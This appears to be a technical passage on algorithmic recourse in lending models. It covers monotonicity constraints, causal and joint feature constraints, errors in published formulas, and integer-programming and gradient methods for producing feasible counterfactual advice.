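If a model is not monotonic, an applicant can be refused for going further than the recommended change. Barocas and colleagues list monotonicity among the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. They imagine a model that has learned to favour people who have spent two to four years in their current job, but not those who have stayed for five or more. Suppose a lender using this model tells an applicant with one year in the job that two would be enough. If the applicant waits another four years before reapplying, to be safe, the lender will refuse them again. A direction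 constraint does not prevent this overshooting, because staying in a job longer is a change that the applicant can make and that the lender recommended.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that many changes happen gradually, and without monotonicity a person who gets only part of the way to the target may be worse off than when they started. In another of their examples, more debt counts against applicants below a certain income and in favour of those above it. If an applicant pays off debt as advised and also gets a large raise, the repayments could lower their score.

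The same assumption matters for the notices that American lenders send after a refusal, which can name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision. If the notice gives "length of employment" as a reason and the model is not monotone, the applicant cannot tell whether they have been in the job too briefly or too long.

A lender could avoid some of this by recommending a range, such as two to four years, instead of a single value. It could also test whether the advice survives small errors. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) argues that if recourse is to work like a contract, recommendations must hold up under plausible uncertainty, and it presents methods for finding such recommendations. These methods protect people whose features turn out slightly different from expected, but they aren't meant for someone who overshoots by three years.

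### Training the model to be monotone

A more thorough remedy is to constrain the model to follow the right directions. In a linear model, each weight must have the expected sign. Common software for gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, offers a similar option. It rejects splits that would break the required direction and limits the values at the ends of the branches.

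The obvious worry is that such a model will predict less well. Koklev tested this on five credit datasets with three software libraries, training models with and without constraints on the same data and with the same range of settings. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Averaged over the libraries, the constraints had these effects:

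| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Relative loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

For consumer credit, monotonicity constraints lower AUC only slightly. The German Credit result is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, because the test set had only 300 cases. The Give Me Some Credit result is directly relevant to the flipset above, because Koklev's rule is that more payment delays must mean more risk. Losing 0.2% of AUC seems a very good trade for a model that does not favour late payment, although Koklev's models were boosted trees, not the logistic regressions that Ustun and colleagues used.

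Constraining every feature can make predicted probabilities less accurate. On the Polish data, it worsened the Brier score by 12.9%; this score measures the squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. That might not matter to a lender that only ranks applicants, but it would matter to one that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities.

Someone still has to choose the directions. Koklev relied on economic reasoning, earlier research, the training data and a check that higher numbers meant what they seemed to mean, and set no direction for a feature when the evidence was mixed. This is prudent, but overshooting remains possible for the features most likely to have a complicated relationship with risk. Features whose categories have no natural order, such as the purpose of a loan, cannot have a direction.

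A model can also be monotone in every single feature and still favour bad behaviour. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, construct an example with two counts of late payments, one for delays of 30 to 59 days and the other for delays of more than 60. Their model adds a separate contribution from each count, and its predicted probabilities of default include these:

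| Delays of more than 60 days | Delays of 30 to 59 days | Predicted probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 40% |

More delays of either kind always raise the predicted risk. But a borrower with one shorter and one longer delay can lower their predicted risk from 50% to 40% by waiting another month, so that the shorter delay becomes a longer one. The proof above does not rule this out, because the borrower cannot remove the shorter delay from one count without adding a longer delay to the other.

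In Chen and Ye's example, the training data contain nobody with exactly one delay of each kind, so the model fits the data perfectly and no test on those data would reveal the problem. Later data might not reveal it either, if borrowers learn to avoid that combination. Chen and Ye therefore want a further condition, strong pairwise monotonicity, which requires that adding a long delay always raise the risk at least as much as adding a short one. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) had already set out a related rule for credit scores, under which longer delays must count as worse when the number of late payments is the same.

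Chen and Ye prove that models which add up separate contributions often cannot meet the stronger condition. If each extra long delay matters less than the one before, until another makes no difference, the condition requires that a short delay make no difference at that point either. Because a short delay's contribution does not depend on the number of long delays, it can then make no difference anywhere. They solve this by letting the model treat the two counts jointly, which makes it a little harder to interpret. A direction constraint in the action set is a simpler safeguard for the advice. A rule that the number of long delays may only fall excludes the extra month of waiting, although it does not remove the borrower's incentive to wait.

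Monotone models cannot replace the constraints that come from time and logic. If a model correctly counts a past default against an applicant, a solver without constraints would recommend erasing the default. Training a monotone model can make many constraints based on judgement unnecessary, but the action set must still rule out changes such as getting younger or losing a doctorate.

### The American rule on age

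Regulation B has a rule that resembles a monotonicity requirement for age. A lender may use age in a "demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system if the system does not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant (62 or over). Under the CFPB's commentary, a system that gives points for age must give these applicants at least as many as the most favoured younger group. The rule remains in the current text, which includes the April 2026 amendments. The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

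The rule sets a floor for older applicants but does not require the score to rise steadily with age. A lender could give 20 points to people under 30, 35 points from 30 to 49, 25 points from 50 to 61, and 35 points from 62. This meets the condition because nobody under 62 gets more than 35. Yet an applicant refused at 49 who spends two years paying off debt will lose ten points on turning 50, which could cancel out the benefit of doing so. The models that Ustun and colleagues trained on Give Me Some Credit and German Credit avoid this problem because age has a positive weight in all of them.

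Age can matter even when a lender gives no points for it. The commentary describes systems with one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. If the second card covers a wide range of ages that includes the elderly, the regulation does not count the system as scoring age. But an applicant who gets advice at 29 and reapplies after acting on it for a year will be scored on the second card, which may give different weights to the features they changed.

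## Features that change together

If a master's course adds to an applicant's debt, education and debt need a joint constraint, which links features so that a solver must check them together. Some joint constraints only keep a person's record consistent. Others describe how an action changes the rest of the record, and these are harder to write because someone has to know the effects.

In the formulas below, a prime marks a feature's value after the change, so x′ = x + a.

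### Keeping the record consistent

Most models cannot take a word such as "married" as an input, so analysts turn a category into several features that are each 1 or 0. In a one-hot encoding, exactly one of them is 1. If the only categories are married and single, the constraint is

married′ + single′ = 1

An applicant who marries changes both the "single" and "married" features. Without a constraint linking the two, a solver could recommend being both single and married if each raised the model's score.

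Analysts often leave one category out, because its value follows from the others. Kothari and colleagues give the example of a marital status that can be single, married or other, with features for only the first two. The constraint then becomes

0 ≤ married′ + single′ ≤ 1

A divorced applicant has 0 for both. If the analyst had kept the equation from the two-category case, this applicant's present profile would violate it, and the solver would rule out doing nothing. Every action set should allow a person to do nothing, so a quick way to test a joint constraint is to check that it allows this for everyone in the data.

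A thermometer encoding represents a quantity by a row of features with rising thresholds. In the Give Me Some Credit data, Kothari and colleagues record whether monthly income is at least $3,000, at least $5,000 and at least $10,000. Someone who earns $6,000 has the values 1, 1, 0. Anyone who passes a higher threshold has also passed the lower ones, so

(income ≥ 3K)′ ≥ (income ≥ 5K)′ ≥ (income ≥ 10K)′

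Only four of the eight possible rows satisfy this rule. The row 0, 0, 1 does not, because it would mean an income that is both at least $10,000 and below $3,000. If income may only rise, a further rule prevents any of the three features from changing from 1 to 0.

An encoding can also change what a direction constraint should look like. Suppose that two features record whether a person's highest degree is a bachelor's or a master's. Education can only rise, so an analyst might let each feature only rise. But a graduate who completes a master's must change the bachelor's feature from 1 to 0, since it is no longer the highest degree. If each feature could only rise and at most one could be 1, nobody with a bachelor's degree could ever get a master's. These constraints work instead:

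bachelor′ + master′ ≤ 1

master′ ≥ master

bachelor′ + master′ ≥ bachelor + master

The last one stops a graduate from returning to having no degree, while still letting the bachelor's feature fall when the master's feature rises.

### If-then rules

A person without a job works no hours, and a person with a job can work at most 168 hours a week, because that is how many there are. One inequality covers both cases:

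hours′ ≤ 168 × employed′

When employed′ is 0, the right-hand side is 0, so the hours must be 0 too. When employed′ is 1, the limit is 168, which excludes nothing. Any constant large enough to exclude nothing in this case would work. Optimisation textbooks call this a big-M constraint, after the usual symbol for the constant.

If the condition is not already a feature with values 0 and 1, the analyst adds an indicator variable, u, that records whether it holds. Suppose a lender also has a feature for full-time work, which it defines as at least 35 hours a week. For whole numbers of hours, the rules are

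hours′ ≤ 34 + 134u

hours′ ≥ 35u

fulltime′ = u, where u is 0 or 1

The hours must lie between 0 and 34 when u = 0, and between 35 and 168 when u = 1. The solver therefore cannot recommend becoming a full-time worker on 20 hours a week. If the constant were 100 instead of 134, the upper limit for full-time workers would fall from 168 hours to 134. That hardly matters here, but the same mistake in a rule about income could remove realistic options.

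An indicator also solves the problem of the master's course, which adds $10,000 of debt. Let u be 1 if the applicant takes the course, and let r be the amount they repay, in thousands of dollars. Then

change in debt = 10u − r, where r ≥ 0

The applicant can only choose to reduce their debt, but the course may still raise the total. Modelling debt this way allows the feasible plan that the two direction constraints excluded. It also rules out the impossible plan, because an applicant who wants the degree without extra debt now has to repay $10,000.

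### Features that share a clock

Some features move together by a fixed amount. If someone's account history grows by two years, they also become two years older. Kothari and colleagues write this type of link as

change in account history ≤ change in age

The inequality prevents people from gaining history without ageing but allows them to age without gaining history, as happens after a customer closes an account. On its own, it would also let a solver add twenty years to a person's age as a separate action. Kothari and colleagues avoid this in their German Credit action set by making age non-actionable, so that it rises only when a linked feature does.

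That action set has two such links. Each extra year at the same address adds one year to age, and so does reaching one year in a job. Both changes can happen in the same twelve months, so a program that added their effects would make the applicant two years older. Using a single variable, t, for elapsed time is safer. Age then rises by t, and no other feature that measures time can rise by more than t.

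### A matrix for everything else

For rules that fit none of these patterns, Kothari and colleagues list every valid combination of the features concerned and record which combinations a person can move between. The result is a reachability matrix. For highest degree, with rows for the present state and columns for the new one, it would be

| | No degree | Bachelor's | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|
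| **No degree** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bachelor's** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Master's** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The solver finds the person's row in the matrix and must choose exactly one column that contains a 1 in that row. Each column has an indicator variable, which can be no larger than the column's entry in the person's row, and the indicators must add up to 1. The chosen column determines how every feature in the group changes.

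A matrix can express any rule about features with a limited number of values. It could handle the earlier rule on credit lines, which may rise from zero to one but otherwise only fall. But ten yes-or-no features have up to 1,024 combinations, so their matrix could have more than a million entries, and someone has to decide what goes in them.

### Actions with consequences

All these constraints concern links that hold with certainty. A raise usually increases a person's savings too, but by an amount that depends on the person. To deal with such effects, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model in *Algorithmic Recourse*. This is a set of equations, one for each feature, that calculates the feature from those that directly influence it and from a background term for everything else. In their example, the equations are

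salary = U₁

savings = 0.3 × salary + U₂

The lender approves an applicant if salary + 5 × savings is at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, which gives $200,000.

An action is an intervention in this model. It replaces the equation for the feature that the person acts on and leaves the other equations in force. Karimi and colleagues then calculate the new profile in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a raise to $85,000, the steps are:

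1. Abduction: find the background terms that fit the present profile. Here U₂ = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Action: replace the first equation with salary = 85,000.
3. Prediction: recalculate the other features. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so the lender approves. The background term represents what is particular to this applicant, who has $2,500 more than the saving rule alone would give. The calculation assumes that this term stays the same.

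A method that ignored the second equation would recommend that the applicant earn $100,000. This would work, but it requires a raise of $25,000 when $10,000 is enough. Karimi and colleagues also compare the $10,000 raise with saving an extra $5,000, which they find about twice as costly. That comparison is weaker because it depends on dividing each change by the feature's range, whereas in dollars the extra saving is the smaller change.

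Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on 50 people whom a model had classed as bad risks in the German Credit data. Recommendations that ignored causal links cost on average 39% more than theirs when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. They prove that their method can never do worse if the causal model is correct, so the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. However, the size depends on equations that they estimated by linear regression.

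Ignoring these effects can also produce advice that does not work. In another of their examples, a farming team is choosing where to plant rice to raise its predicted yield. A method that treats features as independent might recommend a higher field, but every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which could cancel the benefit. The team could keep the temperature constant with a greenhouse, but a cost function that counts only changed features would assign the greenhouse zero cost, because the temperature has not changed.

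A person can also act on a feature without cancelling the other influences on it. Someone who borrows from family to increase their savings will normally keep saving part of their salary. Karimi and colleagues call this an additive intervention. A structural intervention instead fixes the feature at a chosen value. The difference can change the outcome. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of $5,000 and adds $2,500 from family to their savings. A method that treats the second action as structural predicts savings of $27,500 and a total of $217,500, which means a refusal. Treating the action as additive also counts the $1,500 that the raise adds to savings, which brings the total to exactly $225,000.

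### The borrowed deposit

In the loan example, the cheapest permitted advice was to open a savings account and cut debt by $2,000. Now suppose that opening the account requires a deposit of $2,000, which the applicant has to borrow. The equation for debt, in thousands of dollars, becomes

debt = 2 × savings account + U

Abduction gives U = 8, since the applicant owes $8,000 and has no account. Opening one raises the score by one point, but the borrowed deposit lowers it by one point, so the account no longer helps. Counting what the applicant actually does, the options are now these:

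| Action | Debt afterwards | New score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an account and repay $2,000 | $8,000 | 3 − 4 + 1 − 1 = −1 | 3 |
| Open an account and repay $4,000 | $6,000 | 3 − 3 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 5 |
| Repay $4,000 | $4,000 | 3 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 4 |

An applicant who followed the old advice would be refused again. The action that involves the savings account now has a cost of 5, so the lowest-cost action is to cut debt by $4,000 and leave the account unchanged.

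This answer depends on measuring the cost of the applicant's actions rather than the difference between the two profiles. In the second row, debt falls from $8,000 to $6,000, a net change of 2. Adding 1 for the account would give a cost of 3, and the solver would choose this route even though the applicant has to repay $4,000. A structural intervention that set debt to $6,000 would also understate the cost, because it would cut the link between the account and the debt. To keep that link, repayment has to be an additive change to debt.

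### What an immutable feature freezes

Karimi and colleagues require that if a feature is immutable, its ancestors (the features that influence it directly or through others) must stay fixed too, because changing an ancestor could change the immutable feature in the prediction step. Their example is that if race is immutable, birthplace must be too. This does not test the rule, because nobody can change their birthplace anyway.

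A record of default is a better test of the rule. Low income can lead to default, so the rule would forbid advice to earn more, as it did with marital status. But a raise today cannot affect a default from five years ago. The problem is that the model uses one feature for income at both times. If it had separate features for income before the default and current income, only the earlier one would be an ancestor of the default, and the applicant could still act on the later one.

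Age raises a similar difficulty. If an analyst classed it as immutable but linked it to years at the current address, the rule would prevent the applicant from staying where they live. Classing age as non-actionable instead avoids this. Time affects both features, and staying at an address does not cause aging, which is another reason to give time its own variable.

### When nobody knows the causal model

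The main objection to the causal approach is that it requires knowledge lenders rarely have. Karimi and colleagues accept this in *Algorithmic Recourse* and note in their survey that observational data alone cannot identify the equations or the causal graph, the diagram of which features influence which. They reply that methods using x + a also make a causal assumption, either that features are independent or that people can change some features and hold the others constant at no cost.

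*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in general, nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations linking the features, however much data they have. The proof uses two models with three features, which fit every possible observation and every possible randomised experiment equally well. But if the first feature of a person with the profile (1, 0, 0) had been 0, one model predicts that the third feature would still be 0, and the other predicts that it would be K, which can be any positive whole number. A lender's decision model could approve one of these profiles and refuse the other. The equations do not matter when an action changes only features that influence no others.

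Karimi and colleagues therefore replace the guarantee with a probability. Their first method assumes that the background terms are additive and normally distributed, and it averages over many equations that fit the data. It accepts an action only if

average predicted chance of approval ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation

A larger γ makes the advice more cautious. An action that leads to an average of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1 passes with γ = 1 but fails with γ = 2. The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on similar people, so an individual may do worse than the average suggests. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, both methods gave more reliable advice than methods that relied on a single estimated model. But both require the correct causal graph and assume that no unrecorded factor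 influences several features, so they only partly address the objection.

Another reply is to use only the causal knowledge that someone has. In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) turn this knowledge into rules about one or two features, such as that age cannot fall and that more education implies greater age. Their method penalizes suggestions that break a rule. They tested it on a sample of the Adult census data selected so that high earners tended to be younger, which meant that suggestions that followed the data would often break the age rule. A competing method that looked for typical profiles satisfied the rules only about 40% of the time, which supports their argument that plausibility cannot replace causal knowledge.

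Their rule about education is still loose, because it allows someone to complete a master's and be only a day older. For constraints that are hard to write down, they propose letting people label suggestions as feasible or not. In their test, the method reached nearly 80% compliance with the rule on age after 100 labels. A single inequality can enforce that rule completely, so labels make sense only for limits that people can recognise but not easily express.

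In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues object to a version of the method that uses causal equations. It penalises a feature for differing from the value its equation predicts, which discourages people from acting on that feature directly. The method may then be more likely to change features that have no causes in the model, often birthplace, age or gender. They add that a penalty cannot guarantee that a suggestion is consistent with the causal relations.

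*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines rules from experts with links that an algorithm finds in the data, and enforces both through penalties. The abstract describes feasibility as guaranteed, but the results on the Adult data fall short of that. Only 74.91% of the suggestions complied with the rule that age cannot fall, so about a quarter of them required people to become younger. With the rule linking age and education, 82.92% complied. Mahajan and colleagues' method did worse in the same comparison, at 65.36% and 70.38%. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (Afrabandpey and Spranger, 2022) uses similar rules from experts but rejects any step of the search that would break one, which suits a rule without exceptions better than a penalty does.

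The automatically discovered links in FCx are also questionable. The method penalises suggestions in which two features vary together unless the graph connects them directly. But if education affects occupation and occupation affects income, education and income will vary together without a direct connection. For connected features, the penalty requires a positive relationship, although some causes reduce their effects. Adding these links raised compliance with the rule on age and education from 80.75% to 82.92% on Adult and from 71.20% to 84.32% on Folktables, a larger census dataset. The gain is useful, but it does not show that the links are real, because the score measures only whether suggestions follow the experts' rule.

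Including only links that are certain, as Kothari and colleagues do, can lead an auditor to report wrongly that someone has no recourse. This can happen when the auditor leaves out a helpful effect, but not when they leave out an uncertain restriction. Suppose the applicant with the $75,000 salary can get a raise of at most $10,000 and cannot increase their savings in any other way. The raise leads to approval if the auditor includes the causal link, but without it the total is only $210,000, and the auditor would wrongly report that the applicant has no recourse.

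This could affect Kothari and colleagues' own audit of the HELOC data, which the credit-scoring company FICO released on applicants for credit secured on their homes. One group of features records an external estimate of the applicant's risk. The action set holds these features fixed and doesn't link them to any others, although the estimate would probably improve if the applicant paid off debts. Paying off debts might therefore gain approval for some of the people the audit counts as having no recourse.

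### How specifications go wrong

Even a simple rule is easy to get wrong when someone turns it into a formula. Kothari and colleagues describe the rule on employment correctly in words: people without a job work zero hours. But the inequality printed beside it is

employed′ ≤ 168 × hours′

The two sides of the rule are reversed. The left-hand side is 0 for an unemployed person, so any number of hours satisfies the rule, while an employed person needs to work only 1/168 of an hour, or about 21 seconds, a week. Their text makes a similar mistake when it sets the number of working days to zero as "retired" changes from 1 to 0, which represents leaving retirement rather than entering it.

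Two parts of a specification can also contradict each other. In the appendix on Give Me Some Credit, the feature table allows the indicators for having any or several real-estate loans only to increase, but the encoding rule below it allows them only to decrease. The rules for credit lines conflict in the same way. A program that applied both rules would hold these features fixed, so an applicant could neither pay off a second mortgage nor open a first credit line. The table also allows the indicator for a debt ratio of 1 or more only to increase, so people with heavy debts could not get below that level by repaying them.

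The HELOC rules also get the order of a thermometer encoding wrong. Three features record whether the last late payment was at most one, three or five years ago. Someone who paid late six months ago has the values 1, 1, 1. As time passes, the one-year feature should become 0 first. The printed rule treats the thresholds like those for income and switches off the five-year feature first, which would imply a late payment within the past year but not within the past five.

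Another HELOC rule uses an equation where it should use an inequality. One indicator is 1 if an applicant has at least two cards with a balance, and a second is 1 if the applicant has at least two cards, so the first can never be greater than the second. The printed rule instead makes the second change by the same amount as the first. If an applicant paid off a card and the first indicator fell to 0, the second would fall too, which would wrongly imply that the applicant had closed a card.

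The general formula for if-then rules has a problem with its constant. To make u equal 1 exactly when a change a is at least v, Kothari and colleagues use

M × u ≥ a − v + ε

M × (1 − u) ≥ v − a

where ε is a very small number. They set M to the largest possible change minus v. For a yes-or-no feature that can go from 0 to 1, both numbers are 1, so M is 0. The first line then requires a to be less than 1, and the second requires it to be at least 1. No action satisfies both, including doing nothing. A constant of 2 would work.

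Their example of a reachability matrix also uses two conflicting conventions. Under the definition, the entry in row i and column k is 1 if a person can reach state i from state k. In the caption and the constraints, row i instead lists the states that a person in state i can reach. The example is supposed to let people reduce how much of their available credit they use, but under the caption's convention, someone in the first state could move only to the state in which they use at least 90%.

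Mahajan and colleagues made a logical mistake that reappears in FCx. Their formula for age and education requires age to rise if education rises, and not to fall if education stays the same. Neither rule applies when education falls, so the formula allows a fall, although they state that it rules one out. It would even let a person lose a degree and become younger.

These errors are in the published formulas, and the software behind the experiments may not contain them. They matter for anyone who copies the formulas, and they also show a weakness in Kothari and colleagues' proposal to state constraints in ordinary language so that people without technical training can challenge them. That would help to find unfair or unrealistic rules, but the employment rule was correct in ordinary language and wrong only in the mathematics. To catch such errors, someone has to test the formulas on concrete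 cases, such as an unemployed person who works 40 hours, a graduate who takes a master's and an applicant who changes nothing.

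## How algorithms enforce the constraints

Even with a correct action set, an algorithm can give wrong advice if it breaks some of the rules or overlooks some of the actions. A loophole is an output that breaks a constraint, such as advice to give up a degree, which nobody can follow. A blindspot occurs when the algorithm returns nothing although the action set contains an action that works. This can wrongly convince an applicant or an auditor that there is no recourse. Both terms are defined relative to the action set as written, so if a badly written rule lets people lose a degree, an algorithm that recommends losing one has not produced a loophole.

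An algorithm can prove that a person has no recourse only if it has no blindspots. If it can miss actions, the person may still have recourse even when the algorithm finds none.

### An integer program for the loan example

Ustun and colleagues give each actionable feature a grid, a finite list of permitted changes. Each change has an indicator variable that equals 1 if the person makes that change and 0 if not. Another indicator, u, equals 1 if the feature stays the same. The program calculates the cost of every listed change beforehand, so costs can follow any pattern, such as rising steeply after the first few thousand dollars.

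The invented lender's applicant owes $8,000, has a first degree but no savings account, and needs two more points. Let r₁ be 1 if the applicant repays $1,000, r₂ be 1 if they repay $2,000, and so on up to r₈. Let s be 1 if they open an account, and g be 1 if they gain a degree level. With the plain sum of the changes as the cost, the program is

minimise (1r₁ + 2r₂ + … + 8r₈) + s + g

subject to

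0.5 × (1r₁ + 2r₂ + … + 8r₈) + s − g ≥ 2

u_debt + r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈ = 1

u_account + s = 1

u_degree + g = 1

where every variable is 0 or 1

The inequality is the score constraint, which requires the changes to add the two missing points. The equations require the program to select exactly one entry for each feature, either a listed change or no change.

The program enforces the direction constraint on degree level by listing only "no change" and "one level up" for that feature, so the constraint needs no separate formula. If the list also contained "one level down", which adds a point at a cost of 1, the program would return the impossible action that costs 2. As written, the program returns s = 1 and r₂ = 1, which means opening an account and repaying $2,000 at a cost of 3.

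There are 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible actions here, few enough to check one by one. Larger problems need a method called branch and bound, which splits the actions into groups and discards a group when no action in it could cost less than the best one found so far. For example, the 18 actions that leave the account unopened must get the two points from debt, at a cost of at least 4, so the solver can discard them all once it has found the action that costs 3. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, a commercial solver found the best action, or proved that none existed, in under a tenth of a second.

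Joint constraints are extra lines in the program. To let an action change at most one feature in a group, the analyst adds up 1 − u over the group and requires a total of at most 1. If the applicant could manage either a repayment or a new account but not both, the line would be

(1 − u_debt) + (1 − u_account) ≤ 1

and the solution would become a repayment of $4,000. This rule does not suit a one-hot encoding, in which a person who marries changes two features at once. Causal links can enter the program too. With the borrowed deposit, for example, s drops out of the score constraint.

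### Listing several options

To build a flipset, Ustun and colleagues solve the program repeatedly. After each solution, they add a constraint that bans the combination of features it changed. The first solution changes debt and the account but not the degree, so the ban is

(1 − u_debt) + (1 − u_account) + u_degree ≤ 2

The left-hand side counts how many features match the banned pattern. It reaches 3 only if all of them match, so the ban excludes that one combination and no other. Repeating this for the loan example gives four items:

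1. Open an account and repay $2,000, at a cost of 3.
2. Repay $4,000, at a cost of 4.
3. Open an account, repay $4,000 and take a postgraduate degree, at a cost of 6.
4. Repay $6,000 and take a postgraduate degree, at a cost of 7.

The next attempt is infeasible, which means the list now contains the lowest-cost action for every combination that works. The applicant may still have recourse through an action already on the list.

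Ustun and colleagues set the right-hand side of the ban to d − 1, where d is the number of features, but their program has u variables only for actionable features. If a model had three actionable features and one immutable feature, d − 1 would be 3. The sum over the actionable features could never exceed 3, so the ban would exclude nothing and the program would keep returning the same action. Either the sum must count every immutable feature as unchanged, or the right-hand side must be the number of actionable features minus 1.

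The last two items on the list are poor advice, because the degree lowers the score and the applicant must repay more to compensate. The solver includes the degree only because the bans have ruled out better combinations. Ustun and colleagues' shortcut of dropping changes that go against a feature's weight would remove both items, but it does not remove every padded item. One of their published flipsets, for a credit-card customer, lists a $790 payment as one item and a $775 payment with one fewer month of low spending as another, so the second change saves the customer $15. A stricter ban could exclude every combination of features that contains one already found. But after the $790 item, that would also exclude paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance, which some customers might prefer.

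### What an infeasible program proves

If the lender requires a score of 4, the applicant needs six more points, but the largest permitted changes add only five, so the applicant cannot reach the required score. When the model is linear and all constraints are separable, this addition is enough to show whether the score is reachable, and no search is needed. With joint constraints, the changes that add the most points may be incompatible, so the solver has to check combinations.

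Ustun and colleagues prove that leaving out values between a grid's entries cannot cause blindspots if the grid includes both ends of each feature's permitted range. But their proof maximises the score one feature at a time, so it does not cover joint constraints. Suppose the debt grid has only two entries, no change and full repayment, and the applicant can spend at most $5,000 on repayments and deposits together. Repaying $4,000 would lead to approval, but it is not on the grid. Full repayment exceeds the spending limit, and the account alone adds only one point, so the program would wrongly report that no action exists. A finer grid would prevent this. Ustun and colleagues also describe a version without grids, but it requires the cost to be linear.

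The proof of infeasibility holds only for linear classifiers and for rule-based models that analysts can rewrite in linear form. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing the model with a linear approximation near the applicant. This may find actions, but if it finds none, that proves only that no feasible action exists under the approximation.

Integer programs can also represent some neural networks exactly by adding constraints for each unit of the network. The LiCE method does this, but it also considers how plausible the new profile is, so a failure may mean only that no sufficiently typical profile qualifies. LiCE is also slow. In a comparison in *PAR* (Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026), it took a median of 17.7 seconds per person on the Adult census data and 122.5 seconds on Give Me Some Credit.

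### Gradient search with masking and projection

The gradient of a model gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature. A gradient search repeatedly moves the profile a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest, until the score is high enough for approval. In ElliCE, Turbal and colleagues add masking and projection to this search to enforce constraints. Masking sets the gradient to zero for immutable features, so the search never changes them. After every step, projection moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest value inside it, which also enforces direction constraints.

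Another applicant to the invented lender has $5,000 of debt, no savings account and a first degree. The score is 3 − 2.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. A gradient step of size 0.4 lowers the debt by $200, raises the account feature from 0 to 0.4 and lowers the degree level by 0.4. Projection returns the degree level to 1. The new score is 3 − 2.4 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, which is enough for approval. The applicant could repay the $200 but can't follow the rest of the advice, because a person either has a savings account or doesn't, and the account feature can only be 0 or 1.

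Every value in that profile is within its range, but the action is a loophole because an account feature can only be 0 or 1. Gradient methods tend to produce loopholes because they need features that can change smoothly, whereas many constraints involve whole numbers or several features at once. Projecting each feature separately cannot enforce a rule that debt rises when the applicant takes a master's course. Rounding the result can also fail, since changing 0.4 to 0 lowers the score to −0.4 and the lender refuses the application.

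Turbal and colleagues' own German Credit example has this problem. For a 44-year-old man whom the model refused a loan, the first recommendation included becoming 54.06 years old and having 0.29 more credits at the bank. When age and nine other features were held fixed, ElliCE recommended cutting the loan from 10,127 to 7,073 marks and its duration from 48 to 34.7 months. Turbal and colleagues describe these changes as reasonable in lending, but the new profile also includes a registered telephone, which the man did not have.

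For categorical features, ElliCE adjusts a set of probabilities during the search and then randomly draws one category from them, so the result always satisfies a one-hot constraint. It does not enforce other joint constraints. It also needs a model with a useful gradient, such as a linear model or neural network, which excludes decision trees.

ElliCE's search can get stuck on a neural network, as Wachter and colleagues' optimiser can, so failing to find an action does not prove that the person has no recourse. ElliCE also requires an action to lead to approval under every model in an approximate set of nearly equally accurate ones, so it may reject an action that would work under the lender's actual model.

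### Blocking forbidden values before output

PAR trains a neural network to produce recommendations, so each new applicant needs one quick calculation instead of a separate search. The method divides continuous features into intervals. For every feature that can change, the network assigns a number to each possible value, and a standard formula, softmax, converts these numbers into probabilities. The recommendation is the most probable value of each feature.

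To enforce a direction constraint, PAR replaces the network's scores for forbidden values before it calculates the probabilities. Suppose the network gives no degree a score of 2, a first degree 1 and a postgraduate degree −1. Without the replacement, the probability of "no degree" is about 71%, and an applicant with a first degree would get the impossible advice to have no degree. If PAR replaces the 2 with a very large negative number, that probability becomes practically zero and the probability of a first degree rises to 88%. Sabu and colleagues describe the replacement only as "a large integer", but it must be negative, because a large positive one would make the forbidden value almost certain.

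PAR can also enforce rules of the form "if education rises, age must rise". It adds the network's numbers for each pair of values, blocks the forbidden pairs and picks the best remaining pair. Age is divided into intervals, though, so it counts as rising only when it reaches the next one. If one interval ran from 38 to 44, a 38-year-old who took a degree would have to turn 45 to count as older.

In the comparison, the rates below give the share of people whose prediction the method changed, followed by the share of recommendations that kept the rules on fixed features and directions:

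| Method | Adult | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 93.6% / 100% | 95.4% / 100% | 85.7% / 100% |
| PAR with a further local search | 98.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99.2% / 100% |
| LiCE | 92.0% / 92.0% | 99.1% / 99.1% | 6.1% / 4.4% |
| DiCE | 99.8% / 47.0% | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 91.7% |
| FACE (nearest-neighbour version) | 100% / 57.0% | 100% / 39.8% | 8.9% / 4.3% |

The second figures are not fully comparable. For PAR, they seem to include recommendations that failed to change the prediction, but for the other methods only those that succeeded. PAR was also tested on its own classifier, trained on intervals. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap between PAR and DiCE on German Credit.

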